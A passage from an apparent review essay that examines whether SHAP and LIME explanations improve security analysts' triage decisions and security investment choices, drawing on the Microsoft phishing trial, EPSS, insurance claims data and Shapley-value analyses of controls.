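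The largest experiment is a randomised trial at Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) paid 167 outside security analysts to sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group got the emails an AI agent considered malicious first, and saw the agent's verdict on each email with a short written justification. A second group got the emails in the same order but didn't know an agent was involved. A control group got them in random order.

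Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Most of that gain came from a rule that hides the emails the agent judges harmless. Only 13% to 22% came from seeing the verdicts and justifications. Without the rule, analysts with the agent took about 50 minutes to work through the whole queue, against 57 for the control group, and the difference was not significant. (The paper labels these figures as seconds per email, but they add up only as minutes for the queue.)

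Bono also planted errors in the agent's output by reversing some verdicts and attaching justifications that fitted the email. For example, a malicious message imitating Microsoft 365 got the justification written for a real Microsoft 365 message. The table shows the share of emails that analysts classified correctly.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
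| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 46% | 52% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 54% | 83% |

The differences in the two "malicious" rows are not significant. When the agent correctly cleared an email, seeing its verdict made analysts considerably more accurate. When it wrongly cleared an attack, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. Each analyst saw one such email, so these percentages represent about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52.

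Bono concludes that analysts need not review the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it. But analysts who hadn't seen the verdict caught most of these attacks, which could mean that the verdict and its plausible reasons removed much of the human check. The trial can't measure how much of this the reasons caused, because no group saw verdicts without them. The reasons were also ordinary sentences, not SHAP or LIME scores.

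One possible remedy is to show reasons without a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (2025) does this by giving analysts the evidence for and against each type of intrusion. Another possible remedy is to delay the AI's recommendation until the analyst has thought about the case, but according to *ContextBuddy*, this can lead experienced analysts to rely on the AI too little.

None of these experiments randomly assigned security analysts to work with or without SHAP or LIME scores and then compared how often they decided correctly. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a related trial of better-aligned trust signals, with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, as future work. Its results come from simulations.

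### Explainability-as-Intervention

Almufarreh, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published in August, start from a reasonable complaint. Most papers produce SHAP and LIME charts and stop, without showing that anyone did anything differently as a result. Their answer is a framework called Explainability-as-Intervention, which separates three conditions:

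| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The detector runs as usual |
| Explanation only | SHAP and LIME explain the same detector, and nothing else changes |
| Explanation plus intervention | Predefined rules use the explanations to change how alerts are raised |

The planned interventions were to adjust the alert threshold, group strongly correlated byte and packet features, and refine the triage rules for known kinds of false alarm. The detector, a random forest trained on UNSW-NB15, had 95.3% accuracy, 94.8% precision and 96.1% recall.

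No analysts took part in the study. The paper uses "analysts" for what it calls a simulated expert-driven protocol, in which fixed rules interpreted the explanations. The summary table still includes the claim that the explanations "empowered analysts to validate alerts". The "explanation only" condition also can't show much without people to read the explanations. Computing a SHAP score doesn't change the detector's output, so the results have to match those of the detector alone.

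The headline result is that the false positive rate fell from 18% to 6%.

| Harmless traffic | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|
| Short connections with a high volume of data | 15% | 5% |
| Unusual TCP flags | 10% | 3% |
| High rates of byte transfer | 20% | 7% |
| Overall | 18% | 6% |

According to the paper, the 18% comes from the default threshold of 0.5, and the 6% from a threshold optimised on validation data, which are labelled flows set aside for tuning. SHAP had ranked traffic volume and duration as important, which suggested that the detector was too sensitive to large but legitimate transfers.

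However, moving a threshold doesn't require SHAP or LIME. An analyst can find the new value by sorting the scores and counting. Suppose a validation set contains 1,000 harmless flows, of which 180 score above 0.5 and 60 score above 0.7. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the false positive rate from 18% to 6%, but the classifier then misses any attacks that score between 0.5 and 0.7.

The study therefore needed a comparison with threshold tuning alone, on the same validation data, with both versions set to catch the same share of attacks. Only a drop in false alarms beyond what tuning achieves could be credited to the explanations. Almufarreh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not make this comparison. They also did not report results for each condition separately or measure recall before and after the change, so readers can't tell how many more attacks were missed as a result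 of lowering the false positive rate.

The 18% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. If the accuracy, precision and recall describe how well the forest finds attacks, they imply a false positive rate of about 5.5%, close to the figure after the intervention. The 18% may come from a different test set or a different version of the detector, in which case some or all of the improvement may be an artefact. Even a 6% rate would mean about 60,000 false alarms a day on the example network with a million connections.

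The design is still better than the experiment. The "explanation only" condition would answer this section's question if it were run with real analysts, and a fourth condition with plain threshold tuning would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the adjustment. Almufarreh and colleagues list most of this as future work. They also cite a 2026 conference paper by Goncalves and Alomari, whose title describes a user study of SHAP and LIME in Amazon's GuardDuty, a service that raises alerts about cloud accounts. They say it found that both methods made the alerts easier to interpret, but they don't say whether people made better decisions.

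### What a list of scores leaves out

A SHAP or LIME explanation answers one question, which is what moved the model's score. An analyst looking at the password-guessing alert from the first section has several others:

| Analyst's question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Which measurements raised the score? | SHAP or LIME |
| Which accounts did the intruder try, and did any login succeed? | The login server's log |
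| Is the source a company machine running an approved test? | The list of the company's own systems |
| Has this address caused trouble before? | Past incidents |
| What should I do now? | The team's playbook, its written procedure for each kind of incident |

The practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed asked for most of the items in the lower rows of the table. They wanted to know who was attacking and why, whether the event resembled earlier ones, and which addresses or ports to block. One suggested showing how experienced colleagues had ranked similar alerts. Rastogi and colleagues' respondents likewise preferred step-by-step instructions to general advice.

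The practitioners also disagreed on some points. One thought that suggested actions might duplicate or contradict the playbook management had already approved. Another pointed out that a wrong instruction is riskier than a wrong explanation, since somebody may carry it out. Several worried that explanations would add to their reading, or persuade a colleague to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. One said he knew of nobody who reacts to an alert without investigating it first, which limits how much time any explanation can save.

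### Turning scores into text or rules

Researchers in this area reply that a bar chart of scores isn't enough by itself, but that software can turn it into something an analyst can use. Ndichu and colleagues see large language models as a natural way to translate feature scores into analysts' language. Their survey finds that the most persistent obstacles are poor integration with existing tools, explanations that don't match security concepts, and delays during live investigations.

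In *Can LLMs Explain AI?* (2026), Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues tested how well this translation works. They first gave two language models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, a sample of the data and of a random forest's predictions, and asked which features mattered most. On average, GPT-5 named two of the three features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest, and GPT-OSS-20B named one. On one dataset, both models gave weight to the "user agent", which identifies the browser, although its SHAP importance was close to zero. The feature sounds relevant to detecting attacks, so the models probably relied on general knowledge and not on the forest.

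Adding the SHAP and LIME results to the prompt made the text match them much more closely, which is unsurprising because the prompt now contained them. Freitas and colleagues showed 38 people the plain charts and both models' texts. Twenty-two preferred GPT-5's text, 13 preferred GPT-OSS-20B's and 3 preferred the charts alone. Only six of the 38 rated their knowledge of cybersecurity as advanced. When asked what would suit technical readers, 21 approved of the charts, while 19 and 23 approved of the two texts. Rastogi and colleagues' respondents, who were security professionals, preferred charts to long text. Text may therefore mainly help people who are new to the subject. Neither study measured decisions.

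Having a language model reword SHAP scores adds no information. "This source opened far more connections than usual" is easier to read than a SHAP score of 0.30, but it doesn't tell the analyst whether a login succeeded. It is better to give the language model more information. Ndichu and colleagues describe a system called PAIEL, which adds protocol details and other context to the prompt. Analysts judged its explanations of network events more accurate and more useful for taking action than a baseline model's. These ratings don't show whether analysts made more correct decisions, and the benefit may come from the added context more than from explaining the detector.

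Analysts don't have to read explanations that have been turned into rules. Ahmed and colleagues proposed using LIME conditions as firewall rules, and Explainability-as-Intervention turns explanations into triage rules. Evidence for either kind of rule has to come from a test on the organisation's own traffic. To be fair, the test should compare it with a rule that someone wrote after looking through the false alarms directly.

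A fair trial of text explanations would need a similar comparison, in which one group of analysts gets the alert with its context in plain language and another gets the same text plus a sentence or two based on SHAP. The trial would also need to include some wrong verdicts from the detector, because explanations could do the most damage when they give fluent reasons for a wrong verdict.

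## Have SHAP and LIME explanations guided security spending?

Several research groups have based advice about security spending on SHAP, LIME or a similar ranking of features. None reports that an organisation bought anything as a result, so none could measure whether such a purchase worked. The closest to a success is a widely used scoring system for software flaws, but the teams that use it act on the scores, and the SHAP charts behind them have little visible influence on those teams' decisions.

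Most of the models in these studies predict staff opinions, audit fees or the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw, rather than detect attacks. These predictions seem more relevant to budgets than a measure such as "bytes sent", but how relevant depends on what the researchers trained the model to predict.

### A survey at three state-owned enterprises

Shikonde and Wa Nkongolo (2025), in *A Proactive Insider Threat Management Framework Using Explainable Machine Learning*, made the most direct attempt to guide security spending with SHAP and LIME. They wanted to help state-owned enterprises deal with insider threats, meaning harm done by people with legitimate access, such as employees and contractors. Citing the forensic comparison by Hermosilla and colleagues, they set out to adapt the two methods from forensics to investment decisions.

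Sixty people, 20 from each of three enterprises, completed an online questionnaire. Many questions asked them to rate their employer, for instance on how regularly it reviews its audit logs (records of who did what on a system). Of the 60, 37 (61.7%) reported improper sharing of information as an insider threat and 28 (46.7%) reported unauthorised access. The researchers turned the ratings into scores out of five for security maturity (how developed an organisation's practices are), threat awareness, access control and policy, and also calculated an overall score.

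They then fitted two models. The first was a hidden Markov model, which represents something that moves between states that can't be observed directly, each of which tends to produce certain visible signs. Here the signs were the scores, and the states were Basic, Developing and Advanced maturity. The model classified all three enterprises as Developing, with a reported confidence of 97% to 98%.

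| Enterprise | Staff in Basic | Staff in Developing | Staff in Advanced | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 10 | 4 | 98.2% |
| Second | 4 | 10 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Third | 5 | 11 | 4 | 98.0% |

The model classified individual employees, and each enterprise received the most common label among its staff. The confidence figure is the model's average certainty about individual questionnaires, not the probability that the enterprise belongs in the class. At two of the three enterprises, only half the respondents were in the class assigned to the enterprise.

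A hidden Markov model also estimates how likely each state is to follow another. Shikonde and Wa Nkongolo read these estimates as an enterprise's chances of moving between states, but the survey took place only once, so the estimates describe the order of questionnaires in the file, not change over time. The model gives a Developing enterprise a 20.9% chance of advancing and a 22.8% chance of slipping back to Basic, which Shikonde and Wa Nkongolo treat as a reason for steady investment and a warning against budget cuts. The full estimates for what follows a Developing questionnaire are 22.8% Basic, 56.3% Developing and 20.9% Advanced, close to the overall shares of 25%, 52% and 23%. Drawing the next questionnaire at random would give roughly the same result, so the estimates are no guide to budgets.

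Most of the spending advice came from the second model, a random forest. It sorted questionnaires into three classes, which the researchers had defined by a combined score: Basic (below 2.5), Developing (2.5 to 3.5) and Advanced (above 3.5). They trained the forest on 48 questionnaires, and it classified 11 of the other 12 correctly (91.7%). Eight of those 12 were Advanced, so always predicting "Advanced" would have scored 67%. With so few test cases, the forest's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% upwards.

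A manager who wanted to know how far behind these enterprises are would also get conflicting answers from the framework's two models. The cut-offs put nobody in Basic and two thirds of the test questionnaires in Advanced, whereas the hidden Markov model put a quarter of all staff in Basic and fewer than a quarter in Advanced. The average overall score was 3.7, which is Advanced by the paper's own cut-offs.

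### From a feature ranking to a shopping list

The forest's built-in importance measure divides a total of 1 among 63 features, so an even split would give each about 0.016. The top feature, at 0.081, was vendor breach notification requirements, which oblige a supplier to tell its customers when an intruder has got into its systems. It was followed by regular audit log reviews (0.052), reliable backups (0.044), security obligations for third parties (0.043) and restrictions on who can see audit logs (0.040). The top two features also had the highest SHAP scores, at 0.048 and 0.032.

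Shikonde and Wa Nkongolo advise enterprises with little money to concentrate their spending on these five areas. They say the five account for 27% of the total importance (the published figures add up to 26%) and that investing in them can raise maturity significantly without work on the other areas.

The ranking can't support that advice, mainly because the forest's inputs and labels come from the same answers. The researchers averaged or otherwise combined the ratings into a score, cut the score into classes, and then trained a forest to recover the classes from the ratings. The forest therefore learned an approximation of their scoring formula. The reported overall score matches a simple average of the four section scores (3.34, 3.85, 3.91 and 3.78). In an average, raising any answer by one point raises its section score by the same amount, regardless of how the forest ranks that question.

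The ranking instead reflects which answers best separated one employee's questionnaire from another's. If all 60 people had given their employer 2 out of 5 for log reviews, the answers to that question would not help tell questionnaires apart, and both the forest's measure and SHAP would score it at zero. A manager looking for the weakest control would want log reviews at the top of the list, because everyone would have agreed that the enterprises did them badly.

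The features are also opinions about controls, and an employee who rates vendor notification highly may never have read a supplier contract. Vendor notification ranked highest, but it would not prevent the threat that respondents reported most often, careless file sharing by colleagues. The paper's abstract names limits on audit log access as the most critical control, but the results rank them fifth.

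Shikonde and Wa Nkongolo support the ranking with a correlation of 0.942 between SHAP's scores and the forest's importance measure. This only compares two importance measures for the same model. The two measures also rank items differently below the first two places, with identity management seventh by the forest's measure and third by SHAP.

The researchers also conclude that an enterprise can improve one area at a time, because the features mostly don't depend on each other. They base this on the correlations between the features' SHAP values, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.78 and were mostly below 0.5. But these correlations show only how the attributions rise and fall together across a few questionnaires. Reviewing audit logs is worth much less if an insider can edit them, even if the SHAP values for log review and log protection are only weakly correlated.

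The LIME explanations suggested that the first enterprise was weak on policy and management support, the second was balanced, and the third was good at writing policies but poor at carrying them out. These descriptions may well be right, but LIME explains one row at a time, and each row here is one employee's answers. At best, the descriptions summarise what some of the staff think.

The study's simpler numbers are probably more useful to a budget holder than its SHAP and LIME explanations. Security maturity had the lowest average of the four sections, and the researchers used that average, not SHAP or LIME, to recommend spending on training and better systems.

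Shikonde and Wa Nkongolo report no spending based on their study. They left deployment to future work and suggest following organisations over time to see whether the recommended measures improve security. A rise in maturity would show only that staff gave better ratings, not that the enterprise lost less to breaches. All three organisations were also in the same maturity class, so the survey can't compare a mature organisation with an immature one.

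The questionnaire did include something closer to an outcome, the number of privacy incidents the enterprise had documented in the past 12 months. Twenty-eight people answered "none" and 32 reported at least one. Using this number as the forest's target would have made the ranking more relevant to spending, but the answers look unreliable. The 20 people at each enterprise were describing the same record, so the number of "none" answers should be a multiple of 20. It was 28, so colleagues at one or more enterprises must have contradicted each other.

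### Audit fees after a breach

In *Antecedents to Cybersecurity Breach Value Erosion*, Patwary, Datta and Fabian (2025) trained four kinds of model, including random forests and XGBoost, to predict what companies paid their auditors. Their data covered 261 breaches at 147 listed companies between 2009 and 2020. They counted the statutory audit fee as a direct cost of the breach, and other fees, for work such as consulting and repairing the company's reputation, as hidden costs.

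Patwary and colleagues found that the number of countries a company operates in was the strongest predictor of audit fees. Complex breaches and sophisticated attacks mostly raised the other fees, and companies in moderately regulated industries paid the most overall. They suggest that executives can tailor security investments and incident plans to the company's scope and industry. Their abstract describes the models as explainable but doesn't mention SHAP or LIME.

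The advice is hard to act on because the predictors in the abstract describe the company and the attack, and none of them is a security control. A company can't close its foreign offices to save on audits. Multinationals also pay more for audits in years without a breach, because there is more to audit. Since the data include only breached companies, the models can't separate the cost of a breach from the cost of being a large international business. The abstract reports no company that changed its spending.

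### Phishing losses and insurance

*A hybrid framework using explainable AI (XAI) in cyber-risk management* (Biswas, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) connects a model to the decision of how a company should divide its budget between security technology and insurance against phishing (the use of deceptive messages and websites to steal information).

They first estimate three probabilities: that an attacker is an expert (from posts in hacker forums), that a company suffers a phishing attack despite its security technology and the regulations it follows, and that a filter fails to recognise a phishing address. They use these to calculate the chance of a successful attack, combine that chance with the size of the loss, and then compare the company's position with and without insurance for different attitudes to risk.

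The combination step uses a copula, a function that joins two probability distributions while allowing them to be correlated. For example, a hypothetical company's filter misses 2% of attacks in half of all months, when a successful attack costs $1 million. In the other half, perhaps because the attackers are better, it misses 8% and a successful attack costs $3 million. Multiplying the average miss rate of 5% by the average loss of $2 million gives an expected loss of $100,000 per attack. The true figure is $130,000 because the high miss rate and the high cost occur together, so a company that ignored the correlation would buy too little protection.

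Explanation plays a part only in the early stages of this framework. Biswas and colleagues use interpretable models and pick the ten most useful features of web addresses by variable importance, a ranking similar in purpose to a global SHAP chart. This helps simplify the filter and make it easier to read. The spending recommendation comes from the probabilities, the losses and the company's attitude to risk, so an equally accurate filter that nobody could explain would lead to the same recommendation. Biswas and colleagues also list 18 earlier studies of cyber insurance and mark 11 of them as dealing with security investment, so this kind of advice predates its pairing with explainable AI.

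The framework is presented as something companies could use and insurers could learn from when designing products. A fair test would follow companies that divided their budgets according to the framework and compare their total costs, including premiums, with those of similar companies that did not.

Ciampi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent dynamic cybersecurity risk management framework with explainability and interpretability*, address a smaller decision, which is what to repair first. Their model combines linear regression and deep learning to rank software vulnerabilities, taking into account dependencies between the organisation's systems. The explanation picks out the type of exploit (the code or technique used to attack the flaw), the platform it runs on and its impact. They tested the model on an existing dataset of vulnerabilities and did not observe a team using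 the ranking to make repairs. Such a ranking is still much closer to a decision than a list of network features, because each item on it can be fixed.

### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

Many organisations already use such a ranking, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Every day, it scores the software vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue by estimating the probability that attackers will try to exploit each one within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the scores for free, and the company Empirical Security trains and maintains the model.

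EPSS addresses the problem of limited staff time. F5 Labs, the research arm of a network company that supplies EPSS with data, cites a 2019 study which found that organisations fix only about a tenth of their open vulnerabilities. Choosing which ones to fix is a spending decision, even if it only allocates staff time that organisations already pay for.

The first version of EPSS was a logistic regression with 16 variables, simple enough for a spreadsheet. Readers could see the effect of each variable, and F5 Labs once worked out a score by hand. The second version moved to XGBoost with more than 1,000 variables, and the third used about 1,500. In FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which lists releases up to version 3, the maintainers say that simpler models are preferable for anyone who mainly wants to interpret the effect of each variable. They chose XGBoost because it predicted better.

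After that change, SHAP provided the overview that the coefficients used to give. F5 Labs reproduces a chart from FIRST that ranks the inputs of version 3 by SHAP. "Code execution", which means that an attacker who exploits the flaw can run their own programs on the machine, is among the most important. Like most global SHAP charts, this one doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction, or how its effect differs between vulnerabilities.

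Recent attacks on a vulnerability are missing from the chart, though a security team would expect them to rank high. They are not an input to the daily score, and SHAP can only rank what the model receives, as with the username missing from the password-guessing flow. According to FIRST, when the maintainers tried including recent attacks, the model relied on them so heavily that it gave low scores to any vulnerability without recorded attacks, including those whose attacks nobody had noticed. Continual use of the data would also have leaked information that commercial partners sell. FIRST advises letting direct evidence of an attack override the EPSS score.

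Teams generally act on the score. F5 Labs describes the usual arrangement, in which an organisation picks a threshold and patches everything above it. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares such a rule with the common practice of fixing everything rated 7 or higher on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10.

| Rule | Share of all published vulnerabilities to fix | Share of exploited vulnerabilities covered | Share of fixes that address an exploited vulnerability |
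|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS threshold with similar coverage | 6% | About the same | 47% |

Of the roughly 239,000 vulnerabilities compared, the first rule selects some 121,000 and the second about 14,000. No organisation has all of them, so a company's saving depends on the software it runs. The comparison also counts each fix as equal effort, although taking a factory's control system offline is much harder than restarting a laptop. And it comes from the company that maintains the model and sells support for it. Even so, the eightfold reduction is large enough that much of it would probably remain after correcting for these problems.

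The rule needs no explanation of any score, and subscribers don't get one in the data feed. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*, which documents the feed, lists three fields for each version of EPSS: the score, its percentile and the time of calculation. According to the company's *New Features*, its separate commercial product, the Empirical Score, comes with "critical indicators", which group the contributions of over 2,000 data points under seven headings, such as exploit code, vendor and online chatter. This may be the closest that attributions have come to reaching the people who decide what to repair. Showing that the indicators matter would require a record of how often customers open them and whether they then fix different vulnerabilities, like the log Nyre-Yu and colleagues kept of analysts using TreeSHAP.

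An explanation could change some decisions. A team might discount a high score that came mostly from the vendor's name, or bring a repair forward because working exploit code had just appeared. But for a team with thousands of open vulnerabilities and a score threshold, the easiest procedure is to sort by score and start at the top.

The current version of EPSS is the fifth, which FIRST put into service in June 2026 (Bissett 2026, *EOL Risk Score vs EPSS vs CISA KEV*). It scores more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports an accuracy of 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect model would score 1 and a random guess about 0.025, which matches the company's estimate that attackers exploit about 1 in 40 published vulnerabilities. The measure depends on how well a model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, so it tests the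 scores but not the explanations for them.

Unlike the survey study, EPSS offers a prediction that its developers check against later events, but its effect on losses has not been measured. FIRST wrote that it had no formal case studies of organisations using EPSS, and it warns that the score doesn't reflect an organisation's own defences or how much damage an attack would do. A vulnerability with a high score on an isolated test machine may therefore deserve less money than one with a moderate score on the payroll server.

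### What insurance claims can show

Marsh McLennan, which owns one of the largest insurance brokers, started with a questionnaire about security controls, as Shikonde and Wa Nkongolo did. For *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), its analysts compared organisations' answers on cyber insurance applications with records of cyber claims, then ranked the controls by how strongly each was associated with fewer incidents.

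Hardening, which means configuring servers and other systems securely, for example by switching off unused services, ranked first. Organisations that applied such configurations were around six times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. Multi-factor login, which insurers commonly demand, was associated with a much smaller reduction, about 1.4 times, and only when an organisation used it for all remote access, all administrator accounts and all sensitive data.

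The analysis didn't use a detector, SHAP or LIME. Its advantage over the survey study is that it uses controls to predict incidents that led to claims, whereas the survey study predicted a score computed from the same questionnaire as its predictors. Attributions for a model trained on these data would at least relate controls to incidents, but they still wouldn't measure return on investment.

The result is still a correlation. An organisation that hardens its servers carefully probably takes many other precautions too, and some of the sixfold difference must come from those. Applicants report their own controls and have a reason to overstate them, since the answers affect whether they get cover and at what price. Claims also leave out incidents that were too small to report or that the policy didn't cover.

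Marsh McLennan also has a commercial interest. It earns money from placing cyber insurance and from advising clients on the controls that insurers want to see, and outsiders can't check the ranking because the claims data are private. The same caution applies to an industry figure that Biswas and colleagues cite, that one insurer's security scans of its customers cut ransomware claims by 65%. Unlike the makers of a maturity score, though, an insurer has an incentive to recommend controls that work, because it pays the claims if they don't. Marsh has less of this incentive because it is a broker and mostly doesn't pay claims.

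## What would justify spending money on the strength of an explanation?

Suppose a company had a good model trained on insurance claims, which are a better guide to losses than staff opinions. The model predicts the chance of a breach from the controls a company has, and SHAP shows that missing log review adds more to this company's figure than anything else does. To conclude "so buy log review", a manager has to assume four things:

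1. The feature corresponds to something the organisation can change.
2. Changing it lowers the risk.
3. The reduction is worth more than the control costs.
4. The model holds for this organisation.

SHAP and LIME test none of these, because both describe only the model's output.

### Can the organisation change the feature?

A company usually can't change flow features by spending money, because the intruder decides how many bytes to send. It can change its answer to a survey item such as "we review our audit logs every week" by starting weekly reviews.

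Models of company-wide risk also contain features that nobody can sensibly change. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies that compare security measures with real incidents, describes one study in which revenue was the best predictor of insurance claims. In another, the number of addresses and domains that a web-hosting company manages explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A SHAP chart for either model would probably put size at the top, which would help a buyer no more than the predictors of audit fees did. Size is easy to leave out of the chart, but doing so can make a minor factor look like the main one.

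### Does changing it lower the risk?

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues recommend SHAP for explaining a model, winning stakeholders' support and diagnosing problems. They caution against assuming that it also identifies which features to change.

That assumption is especially risky with security data, because companies often buy controls after an attack. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, shows how simple statistics can then link higher security spending to more break-ins.

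Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, found this pattern in an official survey of Israeli firms. Among 993 firms that knew of the government's security guidance, those with more of the 20 controls studied were more likely to report an incident, even after the researchers allowed for size and industry. A SHAP analysis of a model trained on those answers would probably show extra controls raising the predicted risk. A manager who read the SHAP scores as causal effects would cut the security budget.

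To estimate the causal effect of controls on incidents, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that changes how many controls a firm has but affects incidents only through those controls. Their instrument was whether a firm had fully implemented the guidance, which the government issued in 2017, before the period the incident question covers.

| | Average number of controls | Firms reporting an incident |
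|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented the guidance | 15.8 | 42% |
| Implemented part or none of it | 14.7 | 49% |

The simplest form of the method attributes the whole 7-percentage-point gap to the 1.1 extra controls, or about 6 points per control. In the full analysis, which adjusts for differences between firms, having 18 controls instead of 13 lowers the estimated chance of an incident from 81% to 58% for large firms that use cloud services, or between 4 and 5 points per control.

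The direction of the estimated effect is more convincing than its size. A firm that implements more than 140 pages of government guidance is probably better staffed too, and the method attributes anything those staff prevent to the extra controls. The survey counted attempted attacks that a firm had to handle as well as successful ones. A buyer needs conclusions about particular controls, and Gandal and colleagues draw none.

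A security control can also be a sign of good management. One study in the 2024 review found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the companies that had it were probably better run in other ways, perhaps with backups that worked.

### Is the reduction worth the price?

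To put a price on a SHAP score, someone has to turn it into a change in the probability of a breach and multiply that change by the cost of a breach.

The cost of security incidents is hard to estimate. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports a median yearly loss of nearly $3 million, and an average of more than $28 million for the most expensive tenth in 2024. An expected loss depends on the average, not the median. If both figures describe the same incidents, the top tenth adds at least $2.8 million to the average and the incidents between the median and the top tenth add at least another $1.2 million or so, which puts the average at roughly $4 million or more. Such data probably overrepresents large companies' incidents, so a small firm's expected loss could be much lower.

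### Does the model hold for this organisation?

*Measuring Likelihood in Cybersecurity* (2026) gives three reasons why the probability of an incident is difficult to estimate: many incidents go unreported, datasets are hard to compare, and attackers change their behaviour faster than baselines can be updated.

The same control can also have very different effects. In the studies that *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviews, multi-factor login cut the compromise of individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, but in Marsh McLennan's claims data it was associated with the smallest reduction of the controls tested. The results may differ because companies roll it out unevenly or because Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. A company can't learn which result to expect from a model that records only whether it has multi-factor login.

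### An invented budget decision

For the invented company, a breach costs 2,000,000. Log review costs 50,000 a year and two-factor login costs 30,000. SHAP attributes 6 percentage points of the yearly breach probability to missing log review and 2 points to missing two-factor login.

| | Log review | Two-factor login |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| SHAP score | 6 points | 2 points |
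| Yearly saving if the score is the effect | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| **Net gain if the score is the effect** | **70,000** | **10,000** |
| True effect | 1 point | 3 points |
| True yearly saving | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| **True net gain** | **−30,000** | **30,000** |

Someone who read the scores as causal effects would buy log review first, but given the true effects, log review loses money and two-factor login is the better purchase.

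Staffing could inflate the score for log review. Suppose being well staffed lowers a firm's breach probability by 10 points, and three quarters of the firms that review logs are well staffed, compared with one quarter of those that don't. Staffing then accounts for 5 points of the difference in breach probability between the two groups, and log review for 1. The score for two-factor login could be too low. If firms that attackers often target are slightly more likely to adopt it, their higher risk could make its 3-point benefit look like 2 points.

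The model could still predict breaches very well, since log review is a good sign of a safer firm. Testing it on firms outside its training data would therefore not expose the problem. Adding a column for staffing would help only if someone had measured staffing and knew to include it.

A buyer only needs to know whether a security measure's effect is above the break-even point, which is its yearly cost divided by the cost of a breach. The break-even point is 2.5 percentage points for log review and 1.5 for two-factor login. If a breach cost 4,000,000, both figures would halve, but log review would still not pay for itself.

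### Shapley values with controls as the players

*Explainable Security Investment* (Ho, Zhang and Brucker, 2026) uses game theory differently, with security controls as the players and their combined risk reduction as the payoff. This avoids the problem with "bytes sent", because an organisation can buy every one of the controls. Somebody must still supply the risk reduction for each combination of controls.

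Suppose two controls overlap, such as two products that both catch malicious email attachments. Either one alone cuts the probability of a breach by 6 points, and both together cut it by 8. Whichever control is added first contributes 6 points and the other contributes 2, so the Shapley value gives each the average, 4. That is a fair way to divide the credit, but a company that already has one of the products would cut the probability by only 2 more points by buying the other.

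The same share of 4 can come from very different situations:

| | Each control alone | Both together | Shapley share of each | Gain from the first bought | Gain from the second bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Independent | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Useful only together | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The bottom row could describe two doors into the same building, where locking one achieves nothing while the other stays open.

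Suppose each control costs 50,000 a year and a breach still costs 2,000,000, so each point is worth 20,000. A share of 4 points is then worth 80,000, which makes every control in the table look profitable. But the second control in the overlapping pair adds only 40,000, less than its cost. Buying one of the pair gains 70,000 after costs and buying both gains 60,000, so the company should buy only one. For the controls that work only together, buying one loses 50,000 and buying both gains 60,000.

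Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, explain the same distinction for investment funds. They call the gain from adding one feature its "lift", which depends on which features are already active. They recommend the Shapley value for dividing up a past result, for example to set bonuses. They also suggest comparing a feature's cost with the return attributed to it, which in the example above would lead a company to buy both overlapping products. They note that an attribution can only be as accurate as the simulator that estimates what would have happened with some features switched off.

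Ho and colleagues object instead to the *Harsanyi dividend*, the value a group of players achieves beyond what its members and smaller subgroups already account for. For the overlapping pair it is 8 − 6 − 6 = −4, and the Shapley value splits it equally, which lowers each control's value from 6 to 4. Dividends can be negative even when a combination is worthwhile. If two controls each halve an attacker's chance of success, starting from 100%, each alone cuts it by 50 percentage points and both together cut it by 75. The dividend is −25, even though having both controls is much safer than having one.

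The metric scores each control using two factors that capture its marginal impact. The dividend is never negative when combining groups of controls significantly increases security. The paper also provides a faster, approximate algorithm for large sets of controls.

The explanations are meant to help people without technical training understand why a set of controls makes sense, and Ho and colleagues observe that methods for finding the best set already exist. A negative number beside a useful pair of controls is confusing for a board, but a buyer can take it as a warning that the controls overlap, so the older calculation may suit the purchasing decision better.

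*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) calls it debatable whether the usual fairness rules are relevant to explaining models, and describes two broad families of alternative methods for dividing a total. Fairness matters when separate organisations share a bill. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) uses the Shapley value to split security costs between parties whose systems put one another at risk. In one simple case, two parties that avoid duplicating work on the link between them share the saving equally.

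### Established ways to choose controls

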